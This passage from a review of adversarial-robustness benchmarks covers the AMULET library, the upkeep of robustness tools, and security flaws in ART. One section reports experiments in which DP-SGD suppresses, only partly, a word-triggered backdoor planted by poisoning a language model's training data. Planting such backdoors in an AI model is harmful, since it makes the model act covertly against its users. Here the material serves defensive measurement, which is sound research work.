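### How a defence affects other risks

A defence can reduce one risk and increase another, which a benchmark limited to evasion would miss. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library for measuring such side effects. The library covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack, and unfair treatment of different groups. It groups its attacks, defences and metrics by risk.

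Waheed and colleagues set four design criteria and rated 11 existing libraries on them:

- Comprehensive: the library covers security, privacy and fairness. Seven libraries partly met this criterion, each within one area.
- Consistent: users call all its functions in a similar way. Ten libraries met this one.
- Extensible: users can easily add attacks, defences and metrics. Five libraries met this one, and ART partly did.
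- Applicable: users can measure how a defence affects an unrelated risk. No library met this one.

These ratings are weak evidence that the code is correct. DeepSec is among the ten libraries rated consistent. Libraries counted as extensible if they had a detailed guide for contributors, which shows that the developers welcome additions but not that the code is easy to extend.

Amulet offers stronger evidence that its code is correct. An automatic test rejects any new defence that lacks the function required for the risk it addresses. But DeepSec's faulty version of PGD training could have passed such a test, because it ran and returned a model. Waheed and colleagues therefore also compared their results with published ones. Their PGD attack left an undefended network with 3.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.8% to 3.5% in earlier work. For model theft, Amulet's copies agreed with the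 original model on about 94% of images, compared with 81% in an earlier study. But the earlier study's task had eight classes and Amulet's had two, so this comparison cannot show whether the code is correct.

The extensibility test was to add support for text, which required a new dataset class, a wrapper for language models, and a text version of a poisoning attack with a matching defence. None of the existing modules had to change, and a privacy defence written for images and tables ran on a language model with three billion parameters. However, the wrapper put a classification layer on the language model, so the model still returned one score per class. Face verification would be a harder test because it changes the output and the criterion for success as well as the input.

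The privacy defence was DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of any single record by shrinking large gradients and adding noise. Waheed and colleagues measured the effect of DP-SGD on a backdoor triggered by a particular word, using a training set of 67,349 film-review excerpts. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in per cent.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, strict privacy | DP-SGD, looser privacy |
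|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

DP-SGD can suppress a few unusual records but not thousands that all push the model the same way. The defence would look excellent in a benchmark that used only 67 poisoned records and useless in one that used only 3,367. Benchmarks therefore need to report poisoning results as a curve over the number of poisoned records, just as they need a curve for evasion. The strict setting also lowered accuracy on clean text by up to 7.6 points.

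Another result shows why every test should include an undefended model. Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, because copies agreed with the original more often as the training budget grew. On clothing images, agreement rose from 92.4% to 96.2%. Their table for this experiment has no figure for copies of an undefended model, but their separate study of outlier removal gives a rough baseline of 92.9% agreement on clothing images and 86.5% on CIFAR-10. Agreement on CIFAR-10 was practically the same, at 86.8%, with the strongest adversarial training. The evidence therefore supports an effect on clothing images but not on CIFAR-10.

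Amulet cannot yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD. This may be partly due to its interface, in which each of these defences has its own function that trains the whole model. A design that let defences change separate steps of training, much as BlackboxBench does for attacks, could make combinations possible.

### Comparable results and valid ones

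Standardising an attack makes results easier to compare but can weaken the attack. BlackboxBench runs most of its query-based attacks under both l-2 and l-∞ limits, although some were designed for only one. A low score under the other norm may reflect a poor conversion rather than a poor method. AttackBench's limit on passes similarly disadvantages attacks that need many steps.

Attacks tailored to one model make it hard to compare that model with others. Suppose a standard attack leaves model A with 50% robust accuracy and model B with 55%. Someone then spends a month designing an adaptive attack on B and cuts its accuracy to 30%. B's robust accuracy is now known to be at most 30%, but this does not show that A is more robust, because A might have fallen just as far after a month of the same work.

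A benchmark can keep most of the benefits of both by standardising how it checks adversarial examples while letting attackers choose how to make them. In the pseudocode, an adaptive attack could use its own loss, search method and substitute models, but its images would still have to pass the same `allowed` and `success` functions. The benchmark should publish accuracy under the standard attack, for comparing models, and the lowest accuracy under any valid attack, for judging a single model's security. RobustBench already does much of this. The standard attack should account for anything that all systems in a domain are known to do, such as face alignment.

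Famous defences would still attract more attackers than obscure ones. Giving the same AI agent the same time and computing budget to attack each defence could reduce this difference in effort. The agent might still attack some kinds of code better than others, as happened in AutoAdvExBench, so a failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness.

### Upkeep

A benchmark also needs someone to keep it running as machine-learning frameworks change. In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of 28 robustness tools. They took 11 from an earlier comparison and selected the other 17 from 334 candidates found on GitHub. The search covered only Python projects and favoured popular ones.

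Five tools were active, meaning their code had changed in the 180 days before the study's cut-off date: ART, secml-malware, SecML-Torch, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. The last three began in 2023 or later, so they have not yet needed long-term maintenance. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of such projects become inactive within 3.39 years and that 30% are still active after five years.

One paragraph of the study gives the median as 2.89 years instead. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures the time to a project's last commit, and the higher one adds the 180 days without commits after which the project counts as inactive.

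Over the previous two years, the active projects had medians of 144 commits, seven contributors and 38 code contributions accepted through pull requests. All three medians were zero for the inactive projects. This difference is partly circular, because Owotogbe and colleagues used recent commits to decide which projects were active. Popularity and the total number of contributors do not predict upkeep. CleverHans is inactive, although it has more stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, than any other tool in the study and has had 108 contributors, nearly as many as the 109 for ART, which is still active.

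One difference is that ART has belonged to a foundation, LF AI & Data, since IBM contributed it in 2020. That may help a project outlast its original developers, but a comparison of two libraries isn't enough to establish this. Prospective users should check whether several people have contributed recently, and give little weight to stars or a long list of past contributors.

A small, finished library may need few changes, but it is more likely to stop working as its dependencies age. The table lists the latest dates recorded for four libraries.

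| Library | Latest release | Last recorded code change |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0, July 2021 | April 2024 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, by mid-2024 | 2024 |
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | December 2025 |
| ARES 2.0 | No numbered releases | October 2023 |

Owotogbe and colleagues put the last commit on CleverHans's main branch in 2023. Ecosyste.ms records a later change, which may have been on another branch. Ecosyste.ms' *bethgelab/foolbox* still listed Foolbox 3.3.4 as the latest release in June 2026, with 13,827 downloads in the previous month, so many people rely on a library that has stopped changing.

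Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists the date of ART's last change. Under the 180-day rule, ART would have become inactive in June 2026 unless someone had changed the code by then.

Maintaining a benchmark includes keeping it secure. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in ART's component for Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs on computer clusters. The component runs some settings as Python code, so an attacker who controls those settings can take over the machine. Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) describes another flaw in the same component, in which a malicious model file can run code when ART loads it. Both flaws affect ART version 1.20.1, and Red Hat's entry listed no fixed version as of July 2026. Any benchmark that accepts models from strangers faces this kind of risk and should load them in an isolated environment.

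Fixing dependency versions makes old results easier to reproduce. The installation instructions in thu-ml's *Welcome to ARES 2.0* specify exact versions of Python and three computer-vision packages. But old packages may not run on new hardware, so maintainers also need to update them occasionally and check that the benchmark still gives the same results.

FACESEC and RobFR are not among the 28 tools. FACESEC's recommended setup is PyTorch 1.7 and CUDA 10.1 (the software that lets PyTorch use the graphics processor), both several years old. RobFR has no numbered releases. Anyone who builds a new face benchmark on either should first reproduce some of its published results in the original environment, then update the dependencies and rerun the same tests.
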